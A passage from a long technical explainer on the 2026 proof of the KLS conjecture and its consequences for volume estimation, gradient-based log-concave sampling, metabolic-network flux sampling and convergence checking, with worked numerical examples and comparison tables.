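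The quantum algorithm also accumulates errors differently. A classical algorithm with m stages estimates m ratios separately and needs about m²/ε² points. Zhang's algorithm adds the logarithms of the ratios in one quantum register and reads out only the sum, which takes about m/ε operations. With √n stages and n queries per operation, this gives the n^1.5/ε term. The n^2.5 term comes from estimating the covariance for rounding.

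At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, with constants and logarithms set to 1, the quantum bound is 35 million queries and the classical one is 10 trillion. Most of this difference comes from the dependence on ε. Zhang compares the first term of the quantum bound with the older classical n^3.5 and finds it smaller by a factor of n, but it is smaller than Liu and colleagues' n³ by a factor of only √n. The quantum bound is on the number of queries, and Zhang did not try to minimize the number of quantum gates.

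Zhang also proves that any quantum algorithm needs at least order n queries, even if the body is an ellipsoid with a known centre. The previous lower bound was √n.

### Mixed volumes and unions

Two papers from November 2026 extend volume estimation to several bodies at once. *An FPRAS for Mixed Volumes* (Chen and Liu, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the mixed volume of any n convex bodies in n dimensions to any chosen accuracy.

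A mixed volume measures how bodies combine when we add them point by point. For example, adding a disc of radius t to a unit square gives a larger square with rounded corners, whose area is 1 + 4t + πt². The coefficient 4 is the perimeter of the square, and half of it, 2, is the mixed volume of the square and the unit disc. In higher dimensions, mixed volumes can also be used to count the solutions of systems of polynomial equations and the ways to schedule tasks that depend on one another.

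Leonid Gurvits had conjectured that there is no efficient algorithm for general mixed volumes. In October, *Approximation algorithm for mixed volumes of a constant number of convex bodies* (2026) gave an algorithm for inputs with a fixed number of different bodies, using existing volume and sampling algorithms as subroutines. Chen and Liu removed this restriction, which disproved the conjecture. They write that the main ideas came entirely from GPT 6 Astra. They also asked it, for fun, to estimate the running time, and its estimate was about n⁹⁰⁰/ε²²⁰.

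The sampling step relies on a Poincaré inequality for the sphere, which the paper proves, rather than on the KLS theorem. Better KLS bounds also could not have settled whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, because replacing the √n bound of 1995 with a constant changes the running time by at most a polynomial factor.

In *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026) show that points close to uniform in total variation distance are not enough to estimate the volume of such a union. Suppose 200 bodies of volume 1 in 199 dimensions share a core of volume 0.99, and each has a separate petal of volume 0.01. A sampler that returns points only from the core is within 0.01 of uniform for every body, but it misses all the petals, which make up about two thirds of the union's volume of 2.99.

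The algorithm needs a sampler whose density is close to uniform everywhere outside a region of very small mass. Hit-and-run provably satisfies this condition after enough steps. The algorithm estimates each body's volume by Gaussian cooling and draws about M/ε² random points in total. Its bounds depend on the ratio between the outer and inner radii and do not use the KLS constant.

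## What does the theorem give for log-concave sampling with gradients?

For a smooth log-concave density, the KLS theorem uses one variance, which users can estimate, to bound the number of steps a gradient-based sampler needs. Explicit bounds for these samplers usually rely on a positive minimum curvature of V (the negative log-density), but common statistical models have none. The theorem adds nothing where a good minimum curvature is available, and the large improvements of 2026 came from new algorithms.

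### Smoothness and curvature

Samplers in statistics and machine learning usually work on all of n-dimensional space instead of a convex body. The target density π is proportional to exp(−V), and a program can compute the gradient ∇V at any point, so samplers are usually compared by how many gradients they compute. In Bayesian regression, for example, each point is a vector of coefficients, and exp(−V) is the prior density times the probability of the observed data given those coefficients. Random points from π, the posterior distribution, show which coefficients are plausible.

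Consider the second derivative of V at every point and in every direction. V is β-smooth if it is always at most β, and the distribution is α-strongly log-concave if it is always at least α > 0. The ratio κ = β/α is the condition number. For a Gaussian, κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest.

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has no positive α unless the prior supplies one. Take 400 observations, each with a vector x_i of n features and an outcome y_i that is 1 or −1. With a flat prior, which favours no coefficients over others,

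V(θ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i x_i·θ)).

The second derivative in a unit direction u is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(x_i·u)², where p_i is the model's probability of a positive outcome. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is at most 1/4. If every feature is 1 or −1 and the features are uncorrelated across the observations, the sum of (x_i·u)² is 400 for every u, so β = 100.

As θ moves far out in any direction u, the predicted probability for every observation with x_i·u ≠ 0 approaches 0 or 1. The second derivative of V along u therefore goes to zero and V grows only linearly, so α = 0. The posterior still has finite total mass if every non-zero θ misclassifies at least one observation. But κ is infinite, so a bound in terms of κ is useless.

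One remedy is to add a weak Gaussian prior, which makes α positive. If the prior is centred at the posterior mean and has variance 1/α, the total variation distance between the original and new posteriors is at most α/2 times the original posterior's total variance. Suppose that n = 100 and the largest posterior variance in any direction is 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2. The total variance is then at most 4, so α ≤ 0.005, a prior standard deviation of at least 14, keeps the distance to at most 0.01. With α = 0.005, κ is about 20,000. For a fixed largest variance, κ grows in proportion to n, because the bound on the total variance grows with n and α must shrink to compensate.

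### From the Poincaré constant to a number of steps

The Langevin diffusion drifts downhill on V under constant random noise. Over a short time dt, its position changes by −∇V·dt plus Gaussian noise with variance 2·dt in every coordinate. If ρ_t is the density of its position at time t, then

∂ρ_t/∂t = Δρ_t + ∇·(ρ_t ∇V),

which is the Fokker–Planck equation, as Peyré (2026), in *Logarithmic Sobolev is a Wasserstein P–L inequality*, explains. The right-hand side is zero when ρ_t = π, so the target is stationary.

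To see how fast ρ_t approaches π, divide one by the other. The ratio r_t = ρ_t/π satisfies ∂r_t/∂t = Δr_t − ∇V·∇r_t. The operator on the right is the same one whose eigenfunctions Bizeul and colleagues use in their proof of the KLS theorem. The chi-squared distance of ρ_t from π is the variance of r_t under π. Differentiating this variance and integrating by parts gives

d/dt Var_π(r_t) = −2·E_π|∇r_t|² ≤ −(2/C_P)·Var_π(r_t).

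The inequality is the Poincaré inequality, applied to r_t, and it gives the decay rate e^(−2t/C_P).

Peyré's example of a standard Gaussian target shows that the exponent cannot be improved in general. If the diffusion starts from a Gaussian with mean m and identity covariance, then at time t it is still Gaussian with identity covariance, and its mean is e^(−t)·m. Its chi-squared distance from the target is exp(e^(−2t)|m|²) − 1, which eventually shrinks like e^(−2t). Since C_P is 1 for this target, that matches the exponent in the bound.

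A program replaces the continuous motion with steps of some length η:

x ← x − η∇V(x) + √(2η)·ξ,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. Each step takes one gradient. In a direction where V has curvature β, the gradient part of the step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηβ. If η is above 2/β, each step overshoots by more than the last, so η can be at most of order 1/β. The diffusion needs time of order C_P, so the program needs at least about β·C_P steps.

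This product serves as a condition number, and it is finite even when α = 0. It also has no units. If we measure all coefficients in units half as large, C_P grows by a factor of four and β shrinks by the same factor.

Short steps also introduce an error that depends on the dimension. For a standard Gaussian target, the program's stationary variance in each coordinate is 1/(1 − η/2) instead of 1, which is 1.053 when η = 0.1. In 1,000 dimensions, the average squared distance from the centre is then 1,053 instead of 1,000. That difference of 53 is larger than the standard deviation of the squared distance under the target, which is 45. So η has to shrink as n grows, and the number of steps depends on n even though the diffusion's rate does not.

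### The proximal sampler

The proximal sampler has no such error if it carries out each step exactly. It extends In-and-Out from convex bodies to any V. The first part of a step is the same: it adds Gaussian noise of variance h to every coordinate of x to get a point y. The second part draws the new x from the density proportional to

exp(−V(x) − |x − y|²/(2h)).

The second part is itself a sampling problem, but an easy one if h is small. The quadratic term adds 1/h to the curvature in every direction. With h = 1/β, the curvature of the local density lies between β and 2β, so its condition number is at most 2, even if α = 0.

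Each step divides the chi-squared distance by at least (1 + h/C_P)², according to a theorem that Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity*, quote from earlier work. One way to derive this is to add the noise gradually. Let π_s be the target after adding Gaussian noise of variance s, so that y has density π_h in equilibrium. For any function g of y, let u_s be the average of g over the noise still to come, which has variance h − s. Then

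d/ds Var_{π_s}(u_s) = E_{π_s}|∇u_s|² ≥ Var_{π_s}(u_s)/(C_P + s).

The inequality holds because adding independent noise of variance s raises the Poincaré constant by at most s. Integrating from s = 0 to s = h shows that averaging any function g over the noise divides its variance by at least 1 + h/C_P, where the variance is taken under π_h before averaging and under π afterward.

The second part of a step averages the density ratio in this way. The first part applies the adjoint operator, which shrinks variances by at least as much, so the two parts together give the square.

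With h = 1/β, the number of steps needed is about ½·β·C_P times the logarithm of the factor by which the chi-squared distance must fall. This matches the rough count for the diffusion.

### Variance in place of curvature

The KLS theorem, with the constant of 25 from Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, bounds β·C_P for any log-concave target in terms of λ, the largest variance in any direction:

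β·λ ≤ β·C_P ≤ 25·β·λ.

In the logistic regression, β = 100 and λ = 0.04, so β·C_P is at most 100. If the proximal sampler starts at a chi-squared distance of 1 from the posterior and uses h = 0.01, it is within total variation distance 0.01 of the posterior after at most 394 steps. The same calculation with the weak prior and κ = 20,000 gives a bound of about 78,000 steps.

The lower bound on β·C_P is 4. If the true value were that small, 18 steps would be enough, so the guarantee of 394 steps may be up to about 22 times too large. The uncertainty comes entirely from the constant 25, because the only assumptions about the posterior are that it is log-concave and smooth and has this largest variance.

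Researchers used the covariance in this way before October, but without an explicit constant. For example, *A unified complexity bound for logconcave sampling* (June 2026) replaces C_P with λ·log n, up to a constant factor.

The June result concerns samplers that query the value of V but not its gradient. Its general theorem gives a bound of about n²·λ queries from a warm start, after rescaling so that the region where V is within 10n of its minimum contains a unit ball. If V is β-smooth, that region contains a ball of radius √(20n/β) around the minimum. Rescaling this ball to radius 1 divides λ by 20n/β, so the bound becomes about n·β·λ queries. The derivation does not use α. For the logistic regression, n·β·λ is 400, before constants and logarithms.

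Both bounds depend on the units of each coefficient. Suppose one of the 100 features takes the values 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1. Its coefficient must be ten times as large to have the same effect, so the variance in that direction rises from 0.04 to as much as 4. β stays at 100 because of the other features, so the bound on β·C_P rises to 10,000. Dividing this coefficient by ten before sampling brings the bound back to 100. With an estimate of the full covariance matrix, a program can rescale every direction at once, which makes λ = 1 and C_P at most 25. But no linear rescaling can make α positive if it is zero.

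Estimating λ requires random points from the target. A crude first run can provide them, and about n points are enough, as in rounding. But a run that has not yet spread along the longest direction underestimates λ, which makes the bound too small, and the theorem gives no way to detect this. Still, the user now has to check only how far the distribution extends, whereas C_P in general depends on every possible bottleneck.

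### From steps to gradients

The 394 steps are steps of an ideal sampler, which can draw exactly from each local density. Guo and colleagues give a bound on actual gradients. Their theorem covers any target with a β-smooth potential and a known bound on C_P, including targets that are not log-concave. (For these, smoothness also limits how negative the curvature can be.) For every fixed ν > 0, the number of gradients needed from a warm start is at most

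C_ν·κ_P·[B + log(8/ε)]·(n + κ_P + B + 1/ε)^ν,

where κ_P = β·C_P, ε is the allowed total variation distance, and C_ν depends only on ν. The start must have a chi-squared distance of at most e^B − 1 from the target, for some known B ≥ 1. Any gradients used to prepare the start count separately.

For a log-concave target, the KLS theorem lets us substitute 25·β·λ for κ_P. The bound then depends on the target only through n, β, λ and the quality of the start. In the logistic regression, with ε = 0.01 and B = 1, it becomes about

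768·C_ν·301^ν.

This result comes from substituting one theorem into the other. If β·λ, the accuracy and B stay fixed, the number of gradients grows more slowly than any positive power of n, even if the distribution isn't strongly log-concave. The result doesn't give a usable number of gradients because C_ν is unspecified.

Like the rounding algorithms, this one fixes its number of steps in advance, so the user needs a proven bound on κ_P to run it.

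#### How the sampler saves gradients

Guo and colleagues keep only the noisy points y and generate each one from the previous one with a single call to a local sampler that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. The noise makes the distribution smoother, so high-order approximations work well.

The local sampler starts with Gaussian noise and moves it along a deterministic flow towards the target distribution. The flow's velocity at each point is an average of ∇V over a conditional distribution. Computing this average is a smaller-scale problem of the same kind, so the sampler calls an averaging procedure, which calls the sampler again. After a fixed number of levels of recursion, simple formulas that use a few gradients are accurate enough.

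The exponent ν can be small because a higher-order approximation reduces the error without adding steps. Guo and colleagues take h smaller than 1/β by a factor of order n^γ, for some small γ, which multiplies the number of steps by about n^γ. The error of a local call scales like √n · n^(−γK), where K is the order of the approximation and the √n comes from the typical size of the gradient. Even if γ is tiny, a large enough K makes the total error small. A larger K also increases the constant C_ν.

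The algorithm ends by removing the noise from its last point. Let Z be a position in the local problem and let U = Z + G, where G is noise. Given U, Z has the same distribution as U/2 + Z′/√2, where Z′ comes from a local problem of the same kind with a smaller scale. So the algorithm draws U, moves to the new centre, and repeats. In 1,000 dimensions, 40 repetitions reduce the scale to about one millionth, where the remaining distribution is almost exactly Gaussian.

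#### Finding a warm start

The bound grows in proportion to B when B is large. This is a known weakness of the Poincaré inequality for bad starts, and a log-Sobolev inequality would avoid it.

The program can start from a Gaussian centred at the global minimum of V, with variance 1/(2β) in every coordinate, if that minimum is known. For a log-concave target, ordinary convex optimization can find it. Guo and colleagues show that this start has B at most (n/2)·log(2e·κ_P). For the logistic regression, that is about 315, so the bound on the number of gradients is more than 40 times as large as with B = 1. In general, starting from the minimum adds a factor of about n.

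In the wider setting of Guo and colleagues' theorem, knowing a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is not enough. Their counterexample is a family of targets, each with almost all its mass near a distant location R and a slight dip in V at the origin. V is almost linear in between, and to the left of R − 1 it is the same function for every R. A program that starts at the origin and makes a fixed number of queries therefore gets the same answers for every large enough R, and misses most of the mass. All these targets share one bound on C_P, so no bound on the number of queries in terms of C_P, β, n and ε can hold for a program that starts from a stationary point.

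This example depends on V having a local minimum away from the main mass. For a log-concave target, V is convex, so every stationary point is a global minimum and the Gaussian start works.

### Where the theorem adds nothing

By the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, an α-strongly log-concave target has C_P at most 1/α. For a Gaussian, this bound is exact and equals λ, so the KLS bound of 25λ is 25 times worse. The KLS bound is better only if λ is below 1/(25α), as in the logistic regression with a weak prior.

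Researchers working on faster gradient-based samplers have mostly taken α and β as given and looked for algorithms with a better dependence on κ and n. A theorem about C_P cannot help with that. *Accelerated High-Accuracy Sampling from a Warm Start* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) lists the recent progress. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on accuracy.

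| Algorithm | Gradients | At κ = 100, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncy particle sampler | κ^(1/2)·n | 100,000 |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and earlier proximal samplers | κ·n^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Diffusion simulated by rejection sampling | κ^(2/3)·n^(1/3) | 464 |
| Proximal bouncy particle sampler | κ^(1/2)·n^(1/4) | 100 |

The last row is Chen and colleagues' own result from September 2026. It assumes an α-strongly log-concave, β-smooth target and a warm start with bounded chi-squared distance.

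The ordinary bouncy particle sampler is a smooth counterpart of the particle that reflects off the walls of a convex body. The particle moves in a straight line between bounces. It doesn't bounce while V is decreasing along its path. While V is increasing, it bounces at random times, at a rate equal to how fast V is increasing. A bounce reverses the component of the velocity along the gradient of V and leaves the rest unchanged.

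Chen and colleagues use such particles inside the proximal sampler. The basic proximal sampler draws a fresh y at every step, so it doesn't keep its direction from one step to the next and moves like a random walk. The new sampler usually replaces y with its mirror image 2x − y. This keeps the distance between x and y the same, so their joint distribution doesn't change. To update x, the sampler moves a particle along a curved path around y for half a period of oscillation, with occasional bounces to correct for the shape of V. The offset between x and y then acts as momentum, and the number of steps grows like √κ instead of κ.

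A larger h means fewer steps, but the gradient varies more over each local path, so the particle bounces more often, which requires more gradient evaluations. Balancing these effects gives the factor n^(1/4). GPT-5.6 Sol found the algorithm and its original analysis in conversations with Chen and colleagues.

Finding a warm start can take more gradient evaluations than the sampling itself. Chen and colleagues announce a companion algorithm that finds one with about κ^(7/6)·n^(1/6) gradient evaluations, which is 1,000 in the table's setting.

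Acceleration makes the weak-prior approach to logistic regression more competitive, but it doesn't fully replace a bound on C_P. With the weak prior, κ grows in proportion to n/ε, so κ^(1/2)·n^(1/4) grows like n^(3/4) for fixed ε and λ. From a warm start, the bound from Guo and colleagues' theorem grows more slowly than any power of n, although its constant is unknown.

In machine learning, computing even one exact gradient can take a long time because it requires a pass over the whole data set, so programs often estimate it from a random subset. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling with Stochastic Queries*, show that if large errors in the gradient are exponentially rare, samplers can still reach accuracy δ with a number of queries that grows only like a power of log(1/δ). In convex optimization, by contrast, even Gaussian noise in the gradient forces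 the number of queries to grow like a power of 1/δ.

#### How few gradients can be enough

OpenAI's September sampler, on which Guo and colleagues build, needs n^(o(1)) queries, fewer than any fixed positive power of n once n is large. Each query returns the value and gradient of V. The theorem assumes that the minimum of V is known and that the curvature lies between 1 and 2 everywhere, so κ is at most 2. It guarantees that the output is within 0.1 of the target distribution in total variation distance, but it doesn't limit computation between queries. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the sampler paper among results that an unreleased internal model produced.

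The number of queries cannot drop to a power of log n, according to Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*. They prove that for κ = 2 and a total variation distance of 0.1, every randomized algorithm needs at least

exp(c·(log n)^(1/3))

queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. This holds even from a warm start and even if the algorithm knows the minimum of V and the mean of the target. Gaussian targets with a fixed condition number need only order log n queries, so they are easier than strongly log-concave targets in general.

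The hard targets are close to Gaussians, with a small correction to V that depends on random polynomials of several even degrees, whose coefficients are hidden from the algorithm. At a typical sample from the target, the polynomial of each degree is close to a known negative value. A query reveals the polynomials near one direction but gives little information about other directions. At degree 16, the values in two directions 60 degrees apart have a correlation of only 0.000015. An algorithm with few queries therefore cannot find a point where the polynomials of all degrees have the right values at once. The full construction also has several layers that the algorithm must uncover one after another.

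With c = 1, the lower bound is only 11 at n = 1,000,000. It stays above (log n)² only once n passes about 10^2,100, so it describes growth rates and has no consequences for models people fit in practice.

Zhou and Suzuki also prove that order κ queries are necessary for smooth targets that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, even from a warm start, where κ = β·C_LSI is the condition number. C_P is never larger than C_LSI, so the linear factor κ_P in Guo and colleagues' theorem is also unavoidable for the class of targets it covers. That class includes targets that are not log-concave, so the lower bound leaves open whether order √(β·C_P) steps could be enough for every smooth log-concave target. If they were, the KLS theorem would give a bound of order √(β·λ).

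## Do samplers in use run any faster?

The proof of the KLS conjecture has not made the samplers in use any faster. The theorem does not change their code, and every random walk takes as many steps on a given body as it did before October 2026. Practical samplers have become much faster over the past decade, but because of better software and different algorithms.

In the announcement for Microsoft Research, Zhang wrote that the obstacles to navigating high-dimensional spaces "do not grow without bound as dimensions increase". This is true of the KLS constant, but running times still grow with dimension. The ball walk needs about n² steps in n dimensions, so ten times as many dimensions means about a hundred times as many steps.

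### Sampling a metabolism

Biologists are among the main users of convex-body samplers. A metabolic network model lists the chemical reactions in a cell, and the unknowns are the reaction rates, called fluxes. In a steady state the cell makes each substance as fast as it uses it up, which gives one linear equation per substance. Each flux also has a lower and an upper limit. The possible combinations of fluxes form a polytope, and biologists sample random points from it to learn what the cell can do.

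In December 2020, *Geometric algorithms for sampling the flux space of metabolic networks* still described Recon3D, the largest human network, as out of reach of any efficient method its authors knew. Jadebeck, Wiechert and Nöh sampled a version with 10,600 reactions in *Practical sampling of constraint-based models* (2023). They first used the equations to eliminate dependent fluxes, which left a polytope with 4,861 dimensions and 11,195 inequalities.

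Their sampler was coordinate hit-and-run with rounding (CHRR), which is part of the COBRA toolbox, the most common software for these models. CHRR finds the largest ellipsoid inside the polytope and changes coordinates to turn it into a unit ball. It then moves along one coordinate axis at a time, keeps some of the points it reaches, and converts those back into fluxes. On large models one conversion can take up to about 1,000 times as long as a step, so CHRR keeps only one point every τ steps.

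Jadebeck and colleagues tried many values of τ and measured the effective sample size per second, which is the number of independent points that would estimate an average equally well, divided by the running time. The best τ was about n²/6 for metabolic networks and 2n for simplices, where n is the dimension. Earlier advice was to use 8n².

The Recon3D test used four chains and recorded a point from each every τ = n²/6, or 3.9 million, steps. Each chain took 27 hours to produce 1,000 points on a desktop processor. For the worst flux, the 4,000 points had an effective sample size of 726. That is 21.7 million steps per effective sample, slightly less than n² (23.6 million).

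The proven bound for coordinate hit-and-run grows like n³, which is 115 billion steps here. At the measured speed of about 25 microseconds per step, n² steps would take ten minutes and n³ steps would take 33 days. The KLS theorem removed a factor of log n from the bound, which is 8.5 in this dimension. With all constants set to 1, the bound is still about 5,000 times the measured number of steps. It also assumes that the largest variance is known, and CHRR's rounding does not control that variance.

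The close match with n² is partly luck, since the constant need not be 1, and one polytope can't establish a growth rate. A yeast model with 3,419 dimensions yielded effective samples about seven times as fast as Recon3D. If the number of steps grew like n² and the time per step like n, the difference would be only a factor of three. The shape of the polytope evidently matters as much as its dimension. On simplices the walk is far faster than n³, which fits the bound in *A Tale of Two Walks*, although CHRR's rounding changes the walk's directions.

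Choosing τ well made a much larger practical difference than removing log n from a bound. On Recon1, an older human network, the best τ gave a converged sample with an effective size of 4,954 in 0.32 seconds, while keeping every point took 25 seconds and gave an effective size of 507. The best τ was therefore about 770 times faster per effective sample.

### Samplers that use the walls

A metabolic model comes with an explicit list of inequalities, and several samplers use this list to adapt each step to the nearby walls. They start from a barrier function, usually the log barrier

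φ(x) = −Σ log(b_i − a_i·x),

which goes to infinity at every wall a_i·x = b_i. Its second derivatives describe how much room there is in each direction. The Dikin walk proposes points from an ellipsoid of that shape, so its steps are short towards a near wall and long along it. Stretching the polytope stretches the ellipsoids too, and the walk needs no rounding.

Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives a particle a random velocity and lets it follow a path that the barrier bends away from the walls. Kook, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling with Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a Constrained Space*, made this practical by keeping the model's equations in their original sparse form. They sampled distributions in more than 100,000 dimensions and reported a 1,000-fold speed-up over existing packages on Recon3D. Their program is also in the COBRA toolbox. *Condition-number-independent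 convergence rate of Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with numerical integrators* (2022) cites volume computations in up to half a million dimensions. At that size, n² steps would be 250 billion.

Jadebeck and colleagues caution that comparisons with CHRR, including this sampler's, depend heavily on τ. The 1,000-fold figure may therefore be smaller against a well-tuned CHRR.

The proofs for these samplers rely on a different Poincaré inequality, which measures gradients in units of the local ellipsoid, and not on ψ_n. Its constant is at most of order m, the number of inequalities defining the polytope, and stretching the polytope doesn't affect it. *Polytope Sampling at the Speed of Isoperimetry* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came close to matching this constant with a sampler called PTERRYS, which needs about m steps even from a cold start.

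The table compares proven bounds, omitting constants and logarithms. The bounds for the ball walk and both versions of hit-and-run assume a near-isotropic body and a warm start, and the bound for the Dikin walk assumes a warm start.

| Sampler | Steps | At the size of Recon3D | Proof uses ψ_n or C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball walk, hit-and-run | n² | 24 million | yes |
| Coordinate hit-and-run | n³ | 115 billion | yes |
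| Dikin walk, log barrier | mn | 54 million | no |
| Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, log barrier | m·n^(2/3) | 3.2 million | no |
| PTERRYS | m | 11,195 | no |

A coordinate step takes about m operations, whereas a PTERRYS step takes about m·n^1.37 even with the fastest known matrix multiplication, which is too complicated for real programs. At the size of Recon3D, the guarantee for PTERRYS is about 14 trillion operations per sample, and the guarantee for coordinate hit-and-run is 1.3 quadrillion. But the step count that Jadebeck and colleagues measured for coordinate hit-and-run works out to only 240 billion operations, so it probably does less work than PTERRYS on this polytope despite its worse guarantee.

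The open-source library volesti offers the ball walk, both versions of hit-and-run, and a billiard walk closely related to the reflecting particle that Liu and colleagues use for rounding. The KLS theorem improves what we can prove about the ball walk and hit-and-run, but it doesn't change how the library runs them.

### Can a program prove that it has run long enough?

Now that the Poincaré constant has an explicit bound, a program could in principle calculate a sufficient number of steps before it starts. In-and-Out is the easiest walk to try this on, because Kook and colleagues give an explicit formula for its noise variance h.

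Take an isotropic body in 100 dimensions, a 2-warm start and a total variation error of 0.01. Half of the error goes to the small bias from the limit on proposals. For the other half, the chi-squared distance has to fall from 1 to 0.0001. The number of steps is then

10,000 × 25 × 9.2 × 15.8 ≈ 36 million.

The 10,000 is n², and the 25 is the bound on C_P from Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan. The 9.2 is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the distance has to fall. The 15.8 appears because h has to be 15.8 times smaller than 1/n² to make failures rare enough.

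The explicit theorem of 1995 implies only that C_P is at most 3,330 in this dimension, and the same calculation gives 5.5 billion steps. So for a user who needs a proven bound, the new constant is a large improvement over the 1995 one.

The number of queries is a bigger problem. Kook and colleagues bound the expected queries per step by an unspecified constant times M·log⁴(TM/η), where T is the number of steps and η is the allowed probability of failure. Even if the constant is 1, that is 600,000 queries per step and 22 trillion in total. On the isotropic cube, about 92% of first proposals land inside, so a step typically takes close to one query, but the proof also has to cover much worse bodies.

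Hit-and-run avoids this difficulty on a polytope, where it never rejects a move. Zhang's bound for hit-and-run contains several unspecified constants. Kook and Vempala's has only one that matters here, in the inequality relating their modified Poincaré constant to the ordinary one. If that constant were 1, their bound for the body in 100 dimensions would be 4.5 million steps. Somebody could probably work out its value from their short proof, which would give the first usable certificate of this kind.

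It would still be very cautious. By the diffusion estimate, hit-and-run on the 100-dimensional isotropic cube needs about 5,000 steps, some 900 times fewer. A factor of about 20 comes from using 25 for the Poincaré constant when the cube's is 1.2, and the remaining factor of about 45 comes from the rest of the proof. The user would also need a warm start and near-isotropic coordinates, and the algorithms that provably supply these have unspecified constants.

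### What users do instead

Users decide when to stop by looking at the output. Jadebeck and colleagues run four independent chains and stop when every flux has an effective sample size above 400 and an R̂ below 1.01. R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and it is close to 1 when the chains agree. The Recon3D run only just met the condition on R̂.

These tests can show that a chain has not converged, but they can't prove that it has, as Haraldsdóttir and colleagues noted in *CHRR*, the paper that introduced the sampler. Herrmann, Dyson and colleagues (2019) compared three samplers in *Flux sampling is a powerful tool to study metabolism* and found CHRR the fastest. They also concluded that no single test can fully automate the convergence check, and they recommend looking at plots of the chains as well.

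The KLS theorem gives some support to this practice. Fluxes are linear functions of position, and for the Langevin diffusion the theorem limits how much more slowly the functions that the tests ignore can settle. In a log-concave distribution with largest variance λ, position along the longest direction initially loses its correlation at rate 1/λ. By the theorem, every other function loses its correlation at a rate of at least 1/(25λ), so it can be slower by a factor of at most 25. This bound carries over only loosely to actual walks.

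### Distributions with several peaks

None of this reassurance applies without log-concavity. An equal mixture of two standard Gaussians centred at −D/2 and D/2 on the first axis stops being log-concave once D exceeds 2.

A single test function shows how bad its Poincaré constant is. Let f be −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and let it rise in a straight line across the strip where x₁ is within 2/D of zero. When D is large, almost no mass lies in the strip, so the variance of f is almost 1. The gradient has length D/2 in the strip and is zero everywhere else. Integrating the density over the strip gives a mean squared gradient of at most 0.47·D·e^(−D²/8), and so

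C_P ≥ about 2.1·e^(D²/8)/D.

| Distance D | Largest variance λ | 25λ | C_P is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 650 | 57,000 |
| 20 | 101 | 2,525 | 5.5 · 10²⁰ |

For a log-concave distribution, 25λ would be an upper bound on C_P, but here the covariance gives almost no information about the bottleneck. The usual tests can miss it too. If all four chains start near the same peak, they agree with each other and R̂ is close to 1.

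The posterior distribution of a neural network's weights has separate peaks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's predictions. With the usual priors, a layer of ten units therefore has up to 3.6 million copies of every peak, one for each ordering. A sampler doesn't need to visit all the copies, because they give the same predictions, but the posterior can also have peaks that correspond to different predictions. The KLS theorem doesn't apply to these posteriors, because a log-concave density cannot have separate peaks.

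### Why diffusion models do not depend on the theorem

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, handle separate peaks differently. Training starts with real examples and adds more and more noise to them. For each noise level, a neural network learns the direction in which the density of the noisy examples increases fastest. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and follows these directions while lowering the noise level to zero.

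Adding noise of variance s to the two Gaussians widens both peaks. At D = 10, they merge into one log-concave distribution when s reaches 24. As the sampler removes the noise, each path turns towards one of the peaks while the noise is still large, and half of the paths go to each peak, so no path has to cross the empty region between two narrow peaks.

Kook and colleagues write down the same kind of reversed process for In-and-Out:

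dZ = ∇log π_{h−t}(Z) dt + dB,

where π_s is the target with noise of variance s added and B is Brownian motion. If Z starts from the noisy distribution π_h and the gradient is exact, Z has exactly the target distribution at time h, whatever the Poincaré constant is. A diffusion model's errors come mainly from the learned gradient, the finite number of steps and the slight mismatch between pure noise and the noisiest examples. C_P measures how long a process takes to forget its starting point, and a diffusion model never has to wait for that.

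In-and-Out depends on C_P because each step adds so little noise. In the example above, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0025 in each coordinate. This erases very little of the starting point, so the walk has to take millions of steps. It can't use more noise, because reversing a large amount of noise requires averages over the target, and computing those is again a sampling problem. Developers of image generators avoid this problem because they already have millions of examples from the distribution they want, which someone with only a membership oracle doesn't have.

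### Indirect benefits

The case for a practical payoff rests mostly on methods developed in work on the conjecture. Eldan's stochastic localization, for example, also led to the first n² bound for hit-and-run, and Kook and colleagues point out that the reversed process behind In-and-Out is closely related to this technique. Gu and colleagues built PTERRYS on a version of stochastic localization that replaces the Gaussian noise with noise suited to the polytope. This led to a better guarantee for polytopes, though ψ_n does not appear in it.

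The October proofs may provide more tools. Bizeul and colleagues have already used Song and Zhang's criterion in a much shorter proof, which is easier to check and adapt. Any effect on software will probably take much longer. PTERRYS came 13 years after Eldan's paper, and so far it is a theorem about an algorithm, with no published running times.
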